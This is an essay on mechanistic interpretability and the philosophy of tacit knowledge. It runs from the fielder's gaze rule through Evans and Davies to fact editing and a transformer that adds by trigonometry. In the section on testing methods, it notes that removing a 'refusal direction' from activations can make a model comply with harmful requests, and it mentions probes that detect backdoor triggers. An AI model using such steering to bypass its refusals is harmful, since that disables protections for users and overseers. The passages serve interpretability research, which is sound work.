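# Explaining trained AI systems mechanistically without attributing beliefs, goals or knowledge to them

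## What does it mean to explain a trained system without crediting it with knowledge?

A mechanistic explanation of a trained AI system accounts for what the system does by describing its parts, what each part does and how they work together. It need not mention what the system believes, wants or knows. People who use these systems mostly do use such terms, saying that a chess program wants the centre or that a chatbot knows French. How far a mechanistic explanation reaches, and whether it leaves out anything real, are versions of questions that philosophers asked about people and animals long before anyone trained a neural network. A simple example is a fielder in cricket or baseball who sees a high ball coming and runs to catch it.

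### The fielder and the ball

Suppose that the ball starts at the fielder's eye height with horizontal speed v and upward speed u, and leave out the air for the moment. After t seconds the ball is ut − gt²/2 above eye height, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². It returns to eye height at time T = 2u/g. Putting u = gT/2 into the expression for the height turns it into gt(T − t)/2. For someone standing at the landing point, the horizontal distance to the ball at that moment is v(T − t). The viewing angle α lies between the horizontal and the line from eye to ball, and its tangent is height divided by distance:

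tan α = [gt(T − t)/2] / [v(T − t)] = gt/(2v)

The remaining time T − t cancels, and the tangent grows at the constant rate g/(2v).

A ball with v and u both 15 m/s flies for 3.06 seconds and lands 45.9 metres away. For someone standing at the landing point, the tangent of the gaze angle is 0.33 after one second, 0.65 after two and 0.98 after three, which correspond to angles of 18, 33 and 44 degrees. The gaze keeps rising until the end, even though the ball is falling for the second half of the flight. For someone standing 5 metres too far back, the tangent grows by 0.28 in the first second and only 0.22 in the next, and this slowing growth means that the ball will drop in front of them. For someone 5 metres too close, it grows by 0.39 and then 0.56, and this quickening growth means that the ball will go overhead.

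The same cancellation works for a moving fielder. If the fielder runs forward at a steady speed w and arrives together with the ball, the distance between them is always (v + w)(T − t), so the tangent is gt/(2(v + w)). A fielder who starts 10 metres too deep has to run at 3.3 m/s and sees the tangent grow by 0.27 per second. The physicist Seville Chapman published the result in 1968, and *Base on balls for the Chapman strategy* (Zaal, Bongers and colleagues, 2012) spells out the rule it suggests, which is to adjust one's running until the tangent grows at a constant rate.

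Chapman's proof assumes a steady run and a parabolic flight, and real catches have neither. McLeod and Dienes (1996), in *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball*, give a more general reason why the rule works. If the fielder starts while the tangent is still rising and varies their speed to keep its growth rate constant, the tangent will be positive and finite when the ball comes down to eye height. Since the tangent is height divided by distance, and the height shrinks to zero while the tangent does not, the distance must also shrink to zero, so fielder and ball meet. This holds with air resistance too, provided the fielder can run fast enough.

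Mechanics and a little geometry explain why the rule works, but the fielder doesn't need either to follow it. The rule doesn't use values for g, v or T or compute a landing point.

Skilled catchers seem to run this way. McLeod and Dienes filmed six of them while a bowling machine about 45 metres away fired about fifty balls at each. Their running speeds followed quite different patterns from one distance to another, but the tangent grew at a nearly constant rate. When the experimenters raised the launch angle, so that the ball took about four seconds instead of three to cover a similar distance, the fielder used the extra second to run more slowly. Someone who knew the landing point would presumably have gone there and waited, though McLeod and Dienes allow that fielders might know the place without using that information.

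How fielders catch a ball is a separate question from what they can report about it. Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010), in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, asked eighteen people who thought themselves above average at ball games how they decide which way to run. Only one, a physics graduate student working from first principles, mentioned the angle of gaze, and he was wrong about how it is used. The others appealed to experience or to the top of the ball's arc, which nobody facing the ball can pick out.

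### Conforming, mirroring and knowing

Three claims can connect a system like the fielder with a theory like mechanics. The system's behaviour may *conform* to the theory, which means only that the theory correctly describes what the system does in each circumstance. A dropped stone conforms to the law of falling bodies. The system's inner structure may *mirror* the theory, which means that it has parts or states that correspond to the theory's quantities and act on one another as the theory's steps require. A computer running a trajectory program mirrors mechanics. It stores a number for g, and changing that number changes the answer.

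Or the system may *know* the theory. Knowledge is an intentional state, which in philosophy means a state that is about something. (The word has little to do with doing things on purpose.) Beliefs, desires and intentions are also intentional states. For example, a belief that the ball will go long is about the ball. Someone who knows mechanics can typically state it, apply it to cannon shells or the Moon, and revise it when the evidence goes against it.

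A system whose behaviour conforms to a theory does not necessarily have internal workings that mirror the theory, and even if it does, it does not obviously know the theory. People can also know a theory without using it. A physicist who plays cricket knows mechanics but may still use the angle of gaze to guide their running when catching a ball. W. V. Quine drew a related distinction between rules that fit behaviour and rules that guide it. Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, also works well for fielders, but philosophers dispute how much that success proves.

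Telling conforming from mirroring is hard even for the fielder. In *The predictive outfielder*, Aguado and López-Moliner (2025) built a rival model that combines visual angles with gravity and the size of the ball, and keeps updating an estimate of where and when the ball will land. Under normal gravity, its paths are almost indistinguishable from those of the simple rule. So they put people in virtual reality and made gravity 10% stronger or weaker, which made the two models predict different paths. The paths of the eleven participants whose data they kept agreed better with the model that uses gravity. Fielders may therefore represent some mechanics internally. But the virtual balls met no air resistance and vanished for the last tenth of the flight, so the result may not carry over to a real field. Aguado and López-Moliner themselves lean towards treating gravity as a constraint that describes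 the task, without assuming that the visual system represents it, so a theory can fit behaviour better than its rival without settling what the inner structure is.

We can look inside an artificial catcher. Reed and colleagues describe a small neural network from 2003 that took the changing angle of gaze as its input and gave an acceleration forwards or backwards as its output. A selection procedure kept the variants that got closest to the ball and bred the next generation from them. After about fifty rounds, the network ran as people do. Nobody had written the rule into it, and it contained no sentence stating the rule. Reed and colleagues call what the connections contain knowledge. They say that other psychologists, Shanks and St. John, would not count a rule as implicit knowledge if it is present only in connection weights, which nobody can report. The two sides could disagree about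 this while agreeing on every fact about how the network works.

Which of the three claims the evidence on AI systems supports is the question for everything that follows.

### What training leaves behind

A neural network is a very large formula. Each of its units multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The units are arranged in layers, and each layer feeds the next. The weights stay fixed while the trained network runs, but the activations, which are the numbers the network computes along the way, change with every input.

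Training sets the weights. In the usual procedure, they start out random, and a program repeatedly compares the network's output with the desired one and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The result is a learned policy, the mapping from inputs to actions or outputs that training has produced. Reinforcement learning replaces the desired output with a score, called the reward, that rates the outcome of the system's actions, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. A language model is a network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, and this mapping is also a learned policy. Developers usually train it first on a large amount of text and then, partly by reinforcement learning, into an assistant.

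Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but not what its parts will end up doing, which is why Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe networks as grown, not built. Researchers can inspect every weight and repeat every experiment exactly, which is unusual in science, but this does not make it obvious how the system does what it does.

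In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook conclude that researchers should study complex trained systems as biologists study organisms, by breaking a capacity into sub-tasks, looking for the part that carries out each one, and interfering with the parts to check. One of their examples is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP could mistake an apple for a phone if the apple had a label reading "phone" stuck on it, a failure that ordinary reliability testing would not have revealed in advance. Researchers then found units inside CLIP that respond to both pictures and written words, which explained the mistake.

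### What counts as a mechanistic explanation

Philosophers of science define a mechanism as a set of entities and activities organised so as to produce some phenomenon, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) applies this definition to neural networks. A mechanistic explanation identifies the parts and their organisation, which shows what would change if someone altered one of the parts. "The tangent grows at a constant rate" describes a regularity and does not yet explain anything in this sense. Mechanisms also nest. A firing neuron is part of a brain mechanism and contains its own mechanism of ion channels that open and close, and neither level is the only correct one. An explanation of a network therefore need not go down to single multiplications.

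In a well-known example, a language model given the sequence A B C A B tends to continue with C. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens in a small two-layer model that researchers analysed in 2021. The mechanism consists of two attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another. The first head adds information about the previous word to each position, so the position of C carries information about B. When B appears again, the second head matches it to the information at C's position and makes C the likely next word. Switching off such heads makes the model worse at picking up patterns from its input.

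This explanation doesn't attribute to the model a belief that sequences repeat, but it does refer to a trace *of B*, which is already a modest way of talking about content. Williams and colleagues distinguish the vehicle of a representation, here a pattern of activations, from its content, which is what the pattern encodes. Most mechanistic explanations of networks use both notions. Whether such representations ever amount to beliefs is a separate question.

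Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the model's. These two terms correspond closely to conforming and mirroring.

### How researchers test what is inside

The easiest method is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from a network's activations. The simplest kind computes Wh + b, where h is the list of activations at one layer and W and b are the probe's trained parameters, and converts the result into a prediction. If the predictions are accurate on new inputs, the activations contain information about the property, but later layers may not use it.

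The catching network's input, the changing angle of gaze, is a good clue to whether the ball will land in front of or behind the catcher, so a probe might well read a rough landing point from the network's activations. It would be a mistake to conclude from this that the network works out the landing point and heads for it.

A probe may also pick up something that merely correlates with the property, as word frequency does with part of speech, and a powerful probe may compute the property itself. To check, researchers train the same probe on random labels and see how much worse it does. If it scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on random ones, most of its accuracy comes from the probe's own learning. A low score doesn't show that the information is absent, since it may be there in a form that the probe cannot read. Barez and colleagues recommend probes mainly for generating hypotheses and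 for detection, where it matters less whether the model uses the information. In one case they report, a simple probe detected almost perfectly when a hidden trigger had switched a model to harmful behaviour.

To find out what a network uses, researchers have to change the network. They can switch a part off, by setting its activations to zero or to an average value, and see whether the behaviour gets worse. If it does, the part was necessary, at least in that setting. If not, the part may still have contributed, because networks often have several routes to the same output and another can take over.

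The other option is to swap activations between runs, which researchers call patching. For example, they ask a model which city the Eiffel Tower is in, then ask the same about the Colosseum. They then copy one component's activations from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information about the city that the rest of the model uses. Researchers often report the effect on a scale from 0, for no effect, to 1, for the full difference between the two original runs. They can also swap only the portion of the activations that a probe reads, which directly tests whether the model uses the property the probe detects. Such experiments seldom explain a behaviour completely. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit, meaning a set of connected parts isolated in this way, typically explains 60 to 80% of the variation in the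 behaviour.

Steering adds a direction to a model's activations while it runs. To steer refusal, for example, researchers average the activations over prompts that the model refuses and subtract the average over similar prompts that it answers, which gives a direction v. During a new run, they replace the activations h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. Adding such a direction can make a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it can make the model comply with harmful ones. This is good evidence that the direction influences refusal, but it does not show that the model represents refusal in this direction alone, and a direction that works for one model or task may fail for another. Adding a direction can also disturb several things at once or act through pathways that play no part in ordinary runs, so a direction that reliably produces refusals when added may not be what produces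 them in ordinary runs.

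## When does a system follow a theory rather than merely fit it?

Quine drew his distinction between fitting and guiding in a dispute about grammar. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, Quine (1970) imagines two systems of English grammar, an old-fashioned one in the Latin tradition and a streamlined modern one, whose rules differ but pick out exactly the same infinite set of well-formed sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English by the first system, boys at another learn it by the second, and they all end up sounding alike. Both systems fit all the boys' speech, because both describe it truly, but each system guides only the boys who learned it. For Quine, a rule guides someone's behaviour only if the person knows the rule and can state it, and the rule helps to cause the behaviour. Both systems also fit native speakers of English, but neither guides them,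 apart from a few rules they remember from school.

Fitting a rule is the same as conforming to it. Being guided by a rule requires more than mirroring it, since a system could have parts that correspond to the rule without being able to state it. Fielders who keep the tangent of the ball's elevation angle growing steadily, but cannot explain how they choose where to run, seem to fall between fitting the rule and being guided by it.

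### Chomsky's unconscious rules

The linguist Noam Chomsky held that all native speakers are in this middle position. They know the grammar of their language tacitly, and linguists need years of work to write down what every speaker knows. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* describes the general idea that speakers know facts about their language as the most popular view.

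Chomsky argued that people produce and understand sentences they have never met before, without any apparent limit, so they cannot have learned them one at a time. They must have acquired something finite that generates the sentences, and a set of rules is the natural candidate. Quine accepts the argument up to this point.

Speakers also make consistent judgements about sentences they have never thought about. One of Chomsky's examples is "I had a book stolen", which can mean that someone stole my book, that I got someone to steal one for me, or that I had nearly succeeded in stealing one myself. A speaker may notice only one of these meanings at first and recognise the others when someone gives an example. Chomsky thought the example brings out an intuition the speaker already had and teaches them nothing new about the language. Children hear a limited and often faulty sample of speech but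 end up with strikingly similar grammars, whatever their motivation or emotional state. Chomsky inferred that they start out with tacit knowledge of what human languages are like.

*Linguistics is not Psychology* (Devitt 2003) reconstructs another, shorter argument that recurs in Chomsky's work. A grammar is a scientific theory, and good evidence for a scientific theory is good evidence that the things it describes are real. According to Chomsky, a grammar describes something in the speaker's mind, so good evidence for a grammar is already evidence that its rules are psychologically real. Chomsky offered the technical term "cognize" to people who disliked saying that speakers "know" a grammar.

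Quine objects that nobody has explained what would count as evidence for one set of unconscious rules over another. Two grammars can both allow the phrase "the old man", even though one builds it from "the" and "old man" and the other from "the old" and "man". Chomsky thinks one grouping can be right and the other wrong, because speakers tacitly use one of them. But if both grammars allow the same sentences, speakers' judgments about what is good English can't show which grammar they use, and Quine thinks asking them how they group the words wouldn't help.

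Quine argues that unconscious rules add something to the linguist's task only if there are several quite different and manageable grammars for the same language. Someone then has to find evidence that favours one of them. If every alternative to the simplest grammar were hopelessly complicated, one might conclude that all speakers must have the same rules in mind, but linguists could just go on choosing the simplest grammar that fits, as they always have.

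Quine thought such evidence could exist. It would have to lie in what speakers are disposed to do in observable circumstances, perhaps in which transformations or inferences they accept. Chomsky distrusted talk of dispositions because he was about as unlikely to utter any particular English sentence as a Japanese one. This puzzled Quine, since a disposition always concerns particular circumstances, as solubility concerns what happens in water. A linguist can create the circumstances by putting a sentence to a speaker and noting the response. Quine wrote that an inquiry might convince him that speakers have one grammar in mind rather than its equivalent, but that this would depend partly on clearer criteria.

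### A language of a hundred sentences

In 1981, the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a criterion using a toy language with ten names, *a* to *j*, and ten predicates, *F* to *O*. Each sentence consists of one predicate and one name, so there are 100 sentences. *Fa* might mean that Ann is bald, *Fb* that Bob is bald, and *Ga* that Ann is happy.

One theory of this language is a list with an axiom for each of the 100 sentences. The axiom for *Fa* is that *Fa* is true if and only if Ann is bald. A different theory has only 21 axioms. Ten specify who each name refers to, ten specify what each predicate applies to, and the last is the rule that a sentence is true if and only if its predicate applies to whatever its name refers to. Since *a* refers to Ann and *F* applies to bald things, it follows that *Fa* is true if and only if Ann is bald. With n names and n predicates, the list needs n² axioms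 and the word-by-word theory needs 2n + 1, so with a thousand of each, the list needs a million and the word-by-word theory 2,001. As the vocabulary grows, a list soon becomes implausible as an account of a real speaker, but either theory is feasible for Evans's language.

Each of the 100 sentences has the same meaning under both theories, so asking speakers what the sentences mean can't show which theory, if either, describes what is going on inside the speakers.

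Evans answered by looking at how a speaker's abilities depend on one another. Wright (1986) summarises his view as holding that tacit knowledge consists of dispositions to form beliefs about what sentences mean, and that the right theory of a speaker's language must match the causal structure of the physical states, presumably in the brain, that underlie those dispositions. A speaker who embodies the list has 100 separate states. A speaker who embodies the word-by-word theory has a state for each word, and the state for *a* helps cause the speaker to understand all ten sentences that contain *a*. The two speakers agree about what every sentence means, but they learn, lose and revise meanings differently.

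| | One state per sentence | One state per word |
|---|---|---|
| **Learning:** the speaker picks up a new name, *k*, from the sentence *Fk* | Understands *Fk* and must learn the other nine sentences with *k* separately | Understands all ten sentences with *k* |
| **Loss:** an injury destroys one state | Loses one sentence | Loses all ten sentences with that word |
| **Revision:** the speaker discovers from *Fa* that *a* refers to Ann's sister | Changes the meaning of *Fa* | Changes the meaning of all ten sentences with *a* |

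A single observation of this kind proves little. Someone with a separate state for every sentence might still work out *Gk* from *Fk* by conscious reasoning, and an injury can destroy several neighbouring states at once. But if the states are separate, it would be a strange coincidence for an injury to remove exactly the ten sentences that share a word. If this happens with one word after another, and sentences that share a word are also learned and revised together, the list theory is no longer a credible account of the speaker.

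A speaker could also fall between these cases, with one state for each predicate and all ten names built into it. That speaker would lose sentences by predicate but never by name. Some theories are so similar that the evidence may never separate them. For example, the rule of combination could be part of each predicate's axiom, so that the axiom for *F* reads "*F* followed by a name is true if and only if the person named is bald". This theory has 20 axioms instead of 21, but it implies the same losses when a speaker forgets a word. To tell the two apart, we would need to know whether a single injury can destroy the ability to combine words while the speaker still understands each word alone. One injury could do this if there is a single state for combination, but it would take ten if each predicate has its own rule.

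Evans's criterion meets Quine's demand for evidence without requiring speakers to state any rules. It is easier to apply to neural networks than to people, since researchers can damage any part of a network, repair it and start again. It also applies to systems that don't involve language, such as two networks that add the same numbers by different algorithms.

### Davies's conditions

In 1990, the philosopher Martin Davies developed Evans's idea into three conditions for tacit knowledge and argued that a large class of neural networks cannot meet them. *What Do Large Language Models Know* (Budding, 2025) explains the conditions with an imaginary network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with either "Paris" or "Berlin".

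The *semantic description* condition requires that the system's inputs and outputs stand for something, as words do. We can then group inputs by what they are about. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is the main attraction in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, you have to travel to" use different words but concern the same fact.

*Causal systematicity* requires the network's inner workings to follow these groupings. One component or process must take part in producing "Paris" from all the prompts about the Eiffel Tower, and another must do the same for the Brandenburg Gate and "Berlin". Davies calls this a causal common factor. A network that had memorised each prompt separately could give exactly the same answers without any common factors. An intervention would distinguish the two networks, because changing a common factor affects the answers to all the prompts in its group, while changing a memorised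 link affects only one.

This is Evans's criterion again, applied to a different kind of pattern. In Evans's language, the sentences that share a state have a word in common but differ in meaning, whereas the prompts about the Eiffel Tower all express one fact in different ways. A network could therefore have a common factor for every fact and still store its facts as a list, with nothing that corresponds to a rule of combination.

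The *syntactic structure* condition, which has little to do with syntax in linguistics, explains how inputs reach the right common factor. Inputs that belong together must share some physical property that makes the network process them in the same way. In Evans's language, this property is the presence of the letter *a*. In a network, it could be the activation of a particular unit whenever the input mentions the Eiffel Tower.

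Davies thought that networks with distributed representations fail here. Such a network represents the word "coffee" by a pattern of activity across many units rather than by a unit reserved for it, and the pattern in "drinking coffee" may differ from the one in "a cup of coffee". If the two patterns have no property in common, nothing guarantees that they engage the same causal process. Without syntactic structure, the network then has no causal systematicity, and so no tacit knowledge.

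Budding replies that the condition is too strict. Current language models convert words into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar meanings. Budding considers this similarity enough, since it can lead the network to process inputs with similar meanings along the same route even though no part of their patterns is identical.

One part of Davies's worry hardly arises for these models. A transformer, the kind of network behind most of them, starts by looking up a fixed list of numbers, called an embedding, for each word or piece of a word. "Coffee" therefore begins with the same numbers in every sentence, and the context alters them only in later layers. Budding requires closeness mainly for prompts that express the same fact in different words, but closeness is a matter of degree, and embeddings can be close for other reasons. "Paris" and "Berlin" have similar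 embeddings because they appear in many of the same kinds of sentence, yet the network still has to treat them differently. Closeness makes a shared route possible, but experiments on the network are needed to show whether there is one.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

Budding relies on an experiment that Meng and colleagues published in 2022. They studied how GPT-J, an early language model, completes prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in". They corrupted the model's activations so that it no longer answered "Paris", then restored the original activations piece by piece and noted which ones brought the correct answer back. Activations in the middle layers' multilayer perceptrons, which process each position in the text separately, were important.

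Meng and colleagues suggested that these components work like a lookup table. The activations k that the model has computed by the end of the words "Eiffel Tower" act as a key. The component multiplies them by its matrix of weights W and produces a value v = Wk, which carries information about the tower, including where it is. To test this, they computed a new value v\* that would make the model answer "Rome", and changed the weights so that the old key led to it. In simplified form, the new weights are

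W′ = W + (v\* − Wk)uᵀ

where u is a list of numbers for which uᵀk = 1. Multiplying by k gives W′k = Wk + (v\* − Wk) = v\*, as intended. For an input with a different key k′, the output changes by (v\* − Wk) multiplied by uᵀk′. If a reworded prompt has a key for which uᵀk′ is 0.9, its output receives 90% of the change. An unrelated prompt for which uᵀk′ is 0.02 receives 2%.

The edit changed the answer to the original prompt and usually to rewordings of it, and it left most unrelated answers unchanged. Budding points out that in a perfectly systematic network, the edit would change the answer to every rewording and to no unrelated prompt. The actual scores were high but fell short of that. She also describes a model that, after a similar edit made it place the tower in Berlin, mentioned passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. She thinks the edited component works as a kind of causal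 common factor, and that this is preliminary evidence that some language models have tacit knowledge.

Hase and colleagues weakened this evidence in 2023, when they repeated the experiment and found that edits elsewhere worked about as well as edits where Meng and colleagues had located the fact. Budding lists this among her reasons for caution. She says the search may not find the real common factor, or the fact may be spread over several layers that do similar work.

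The formula also suggests that an edit could succeed in a layer that had contributed nothing to the answer "Paris", because the new weights turn the key into v\* no matter what the old weights did with it. A successful edit does show that differently worded prompts produce similar keys in that layer, so a common factor could operate there.

Evans's test of loss would be more direct. Researchers would remove the component's contribution and check whether the model stops answering "Paris" to all the prompts about the Eiffel Tower but still places the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin. A negative result would be hard to interpret, because another component may take over. Even if the model does lose the fact, it may lose others too, since units in these networks often help store several unrelated things.

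Rewording a prompt is an easy test of whether an edit has changed what a system takes to be true. A person who came to believe that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would also change their mind about which river it stands near and which language the ticket sellers speak. The generalisation score that Budding reports covers prompts with the same meaning as the original. The walk past the Brandenburg Gate goes beyond rewording, but it is a single example, and a model could produce it just by associating the tower with Berlin.

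### Is tacit knowledge knowledge?

Suppose the test of loss succeeded and one component turned out to be responsible for all of a model's answers about where the Eiffel Tower is. This would show that the model does more than fit the description "it treats the tower as being in Paris". The description would identify a real part of the causal structure, and researchers could use it to predict the effects of further interventions. But this would not settle whether that part represents anything, or whether the model knows or believes that the tower is in Paris. Davies's conditions require only the inputs and outputs to have a meaning, and, as Budding notes, the common factor itself need not have one.

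The philosopher Stephen Stich argued against attributing knowledge of grammar before Evans wrote. In *What Every Speaker Knows*, Stich (1971) says that being described by a theory is quite different from knowing it. Crediting a projectile with implicit knowledge of the theory that describes its path would explain nothing that the theory does not already explain. Stich compares a doubtful case of knowledge with clear ones and, if they are very different, asks whether anything would go unexplained if we did not attribute knowledge. Speakers differ from the clear cases because they cannot state the rules of their grammar, do not recognise them when a linguist writes them down, and in some cases could never understand them. Stich also thinks that attributing knowledge of the rules to speakers explains nothing further.

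Stich also imagines a Bedouin who always finds his way from an oasis to a village, turning 30 degrees at a dry riverbed. He has never heard of degrees or compass points, so it would be strange to say he knows that he must turn 30 degrees, although one could say he knows that he must turn *this* way. Similarly, a speaker may hear that a new sentence is like certain others without having any concept of grammaticality.

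Evans's criterion shows that the comparison with a projectile goes too far. Nothing in a projectile corresponds to an axiom of mechanics, so no damage to it could make it violate just one axiom. If a speaker has a separate state for each word, these states explain patterns of learning and loss that a description of the speaker's judgements alone does not. Stich's question still applies, though, because the causal structure alone explains these patterns, and it is not clear what calling that structure knowledge would add.

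To mark the difference, Stich later introduced the term "subdoxastic" for states that help to cause beliefs but are not beliefs. *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (Stich 1978) takes one example from experiments by Bela Julesz. Subjects saw two copies of a random pattern of black and white dots, one with each eye. In one copy, the experimenter had shifted a section sideways. The subjects saw this section in front of or behind the rest, but they could not explain why. Presumably their visual systems registered how far the dots had shifted, but the subjects had no access to that information.

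Subdoxastic states differ from beliefs in two ways. People can normally become conscious of what they believe and report it when asked, but they lack this access to their subdoxastic states. Subdoxastic states are also inferentially isolated, which means they lead only to a narrow range of beliefs, whereas a belief can combine with almost any other belief to produce new ones. Suppose you think Chomsky is seriously mistaken if English has a certain rule r. If you also believe that English has r, you are likely to conclude that he is seriously mistaken. You won't draw that conclusion if r is merely one of the rules stored in your language system, even though you use r whenever you speak.

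Evans drew much the same distinction between beliefs and states such as tacit knowledge of grammar. A rat that fell ill after eating a certain food will avoid that food. A person who believes the food is poisonous may avoid it too, but may also feed it to an enemy, or eat a little to get out of an unpleasant duty. A belief can serve many projects, and what it leads to depends on the person's other beliefs and desires. The rat's state only leads it to avoid the food. Tacit knowledge of grammar is more like the rat's state, since it is used for producing and understanding speech and little else.

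Not everyone draws the boundary here. The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that if the mind infers distance from signals in the eye, it must be using those signals as it uses beliefs, so there is some reason to call them beliefs. Stich replied that inference may well extend to states that are not beliefs, and that the two groups would still differ whatever one called them. A post on the Brains philosophy blog, also titled *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, raises the question of what to say when a state has only one of the two marks, as when someone can consciously judge that a grammatical principle holds but never draws any conclusions from it. Stich himself regards representation as a matter of degree. A state represents that p, in his view, to the extent that its causes and effects resemble those of the belief that p, and how much resemblance is enough depends on the purpose of the inquiry.

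A language model's stored facts may be more inferentially integrated than its rules of grammar. A state that makes verbs agree with their subjects may only help choose between "is" and "are", while a state that places the Eiffel Tower in Paris could contribute to travel directions, history answers and jokes. If the same state contributes to all of these, it is much less isolated than Stich's examples. To find out, researchers would have to intervene on it and check a wide range of effects. Access is harder to judge because Stich means both an ability to report a belief and a conscious experience that usually accompanies it, and a model's answers are evidence only about the ability to report.

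Michael Devitt, objecting to Chomsky, doubts that there is good evidence that the rules of grammar are in speakers' minds in the first place. In *Linguistics is not Psychology*, he distinguishes the rules that define a system's products from the rules by which the system produces them. For example, a logic machine derives new formulas from the formulas it is given. All its outputs obey the rules for well-formed formulas, but the machine produces them by different rules, which govern the steps of a proof.

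Devitt's favourite example is the honey bee, which dances on the honeycomb to indicate where food is. The angle between the dance's waggling run and the vertical equals the angle between the directions of the food and the sun. The zoologist Karl von Frisch discovered this system of representation, but how bees produce it is still largely unknown. Something in the bee must "respect" the rule, by which Devitt means that it tends to produce dances that obey the rule. Devitt (2013) explains in *The "Linguistic Conception" of Grammars* that this does not imply that the bee works by that rule. He thinks the same holds for people. A true grammar shows that something in speakers respects its rules, but psychologists need evidence about processing to find out what. Collins (2006), in *Review of Ignorance of Language*, quotes Devitt's claim from *Ignorance of Language* that a competent speaker "could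 be totally ignorant" of the language.

A language model that writes grammatical English is in the same position as the bee. Its output shows that it conforms to the rules of English grammar, but only experiments on its inner workings could show that it contains them.

Chomsky's defenders think Devitt attacks a view Chomsky never held. In *Linguistic Explanation and 'Psychological Reality'*, Peter Slezak says Chomsky explicitly rejects the philosophers' sense of "represent", in which a speaker has an attitude towards a rule as one has towards a proposition. Slezak compares Chomsky's theories to Descartes's account of how we see distance with two eyes. Descartes thought the mind's simple judgement implicitly contains a calculation like a surveyor's, and Slezak takes this to be a mathematical model of an unconscious process. Devitt allows that Chomsky may mean only that speakers embody the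 rules without representing them, as a mechanical calculator embodies rules of arithmetic.

If that is what Chomsky means, Evans's criterion is well suited to testing the claim, but it would support only a thin sense of "know". In a typical mechanical calculator, a wheel that turns past 9 pushes the next wheel forward by one. Removing the part that does the pushing spoils every sum that needs a carry between those two wheels, and no others. The part is a common factor in the way Evans and Davies require, but hardly anyone would say that the calculator knew how to carry before the part was removed.

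## Does a network that adds by trigonometry know trigonometry?

Engineers design the carrying mechanism of a mechanical calculator, but training can produce an adding mechanism that nobody designed. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analyzed one in unusual detail in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a small transformer to add modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. Clocks work modulo 12 in the same way, since three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) pairs of numbers from 0 to 112 and kept the rest for testing. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 56 comes after 55.

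### Adding by turning

Each hour on a clock face takes up 30 degrees, so one can add hours by adding angles. The trained network does something similar with 113 positions, on several circles at once. On the circle with frequency k, each step to the next number is a turn of k × 360/113 degrees, or w = 2πk/113 radians. The network relies on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For each, its first layer converts a number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on the circle.

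For example, 55 + 71 is 126, or 13 modulo 113. At frequency 14, each step of 1 is a turn of 44.6 degrees. With full turns removed, 55 lies at 293.1 degrees and 71 at 286.7. These angles add up to 579.8 degrees, which is one full turn plus 219.8 degrees, the angle of 13.

The network has coordinates to work with instead of angles, so it needs the identities for the cosine and sine of a sum:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

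sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The coordinates of 55 are 0.392 and −0.920, and those of 71 are 0.288 and −0.958. The first identity gives 0.113 − 0.881 = −0.768, which is the cosine of 219.8 degrees. The second gives −0.640, which is the sine of the same angle.

Finally, the network gives each candidate answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)). A third identity turns this into cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc), which is easy to compute because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers that the output weights can contain. The score is 1 if c is the right answer and lower otherwise. The network adds the scores from its five frequencies and outputs the candidate with the highest total.

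One frequency would barely separate the right answer from its neighbours. At frequency 1, the numbers 12 and 14 are only 3.2 degrees away from 13, and they score 0.998. A higher frequency doesn't help, because 113 is prime and the numbers always fill the same 113 evenly spaced places, only in a different order. At frequency 14, the number 14 is safely far away from 13, but 5 and 21 are now 3.2 degrees away, since eight steps of 44.6 degrees almost make a full turn. At frequency 35, however, eight steps lead almost to the opposite side of the circle. The scores for 55 + 71, with all frequencies counting equally, are:

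| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 14 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.97 |
| 21 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 29 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

The wrong answers 29 and 110 tie for the highest score among wrong answers, so the right answer's margin over the next-best answer grows from 0.002 with one frequency to 2.41 with five.

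### How the researchers tested the account

Nanda and colleagues compared the identities with what the network computes. At frequency 14, the quantity that should equal a multiple of cos(w(a + b)) was mainly 44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb). The identity requires the two coefficients to be equal, and they nearly are. At frequency 52, they were 60.5 and 65.5, a looser fit. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores.

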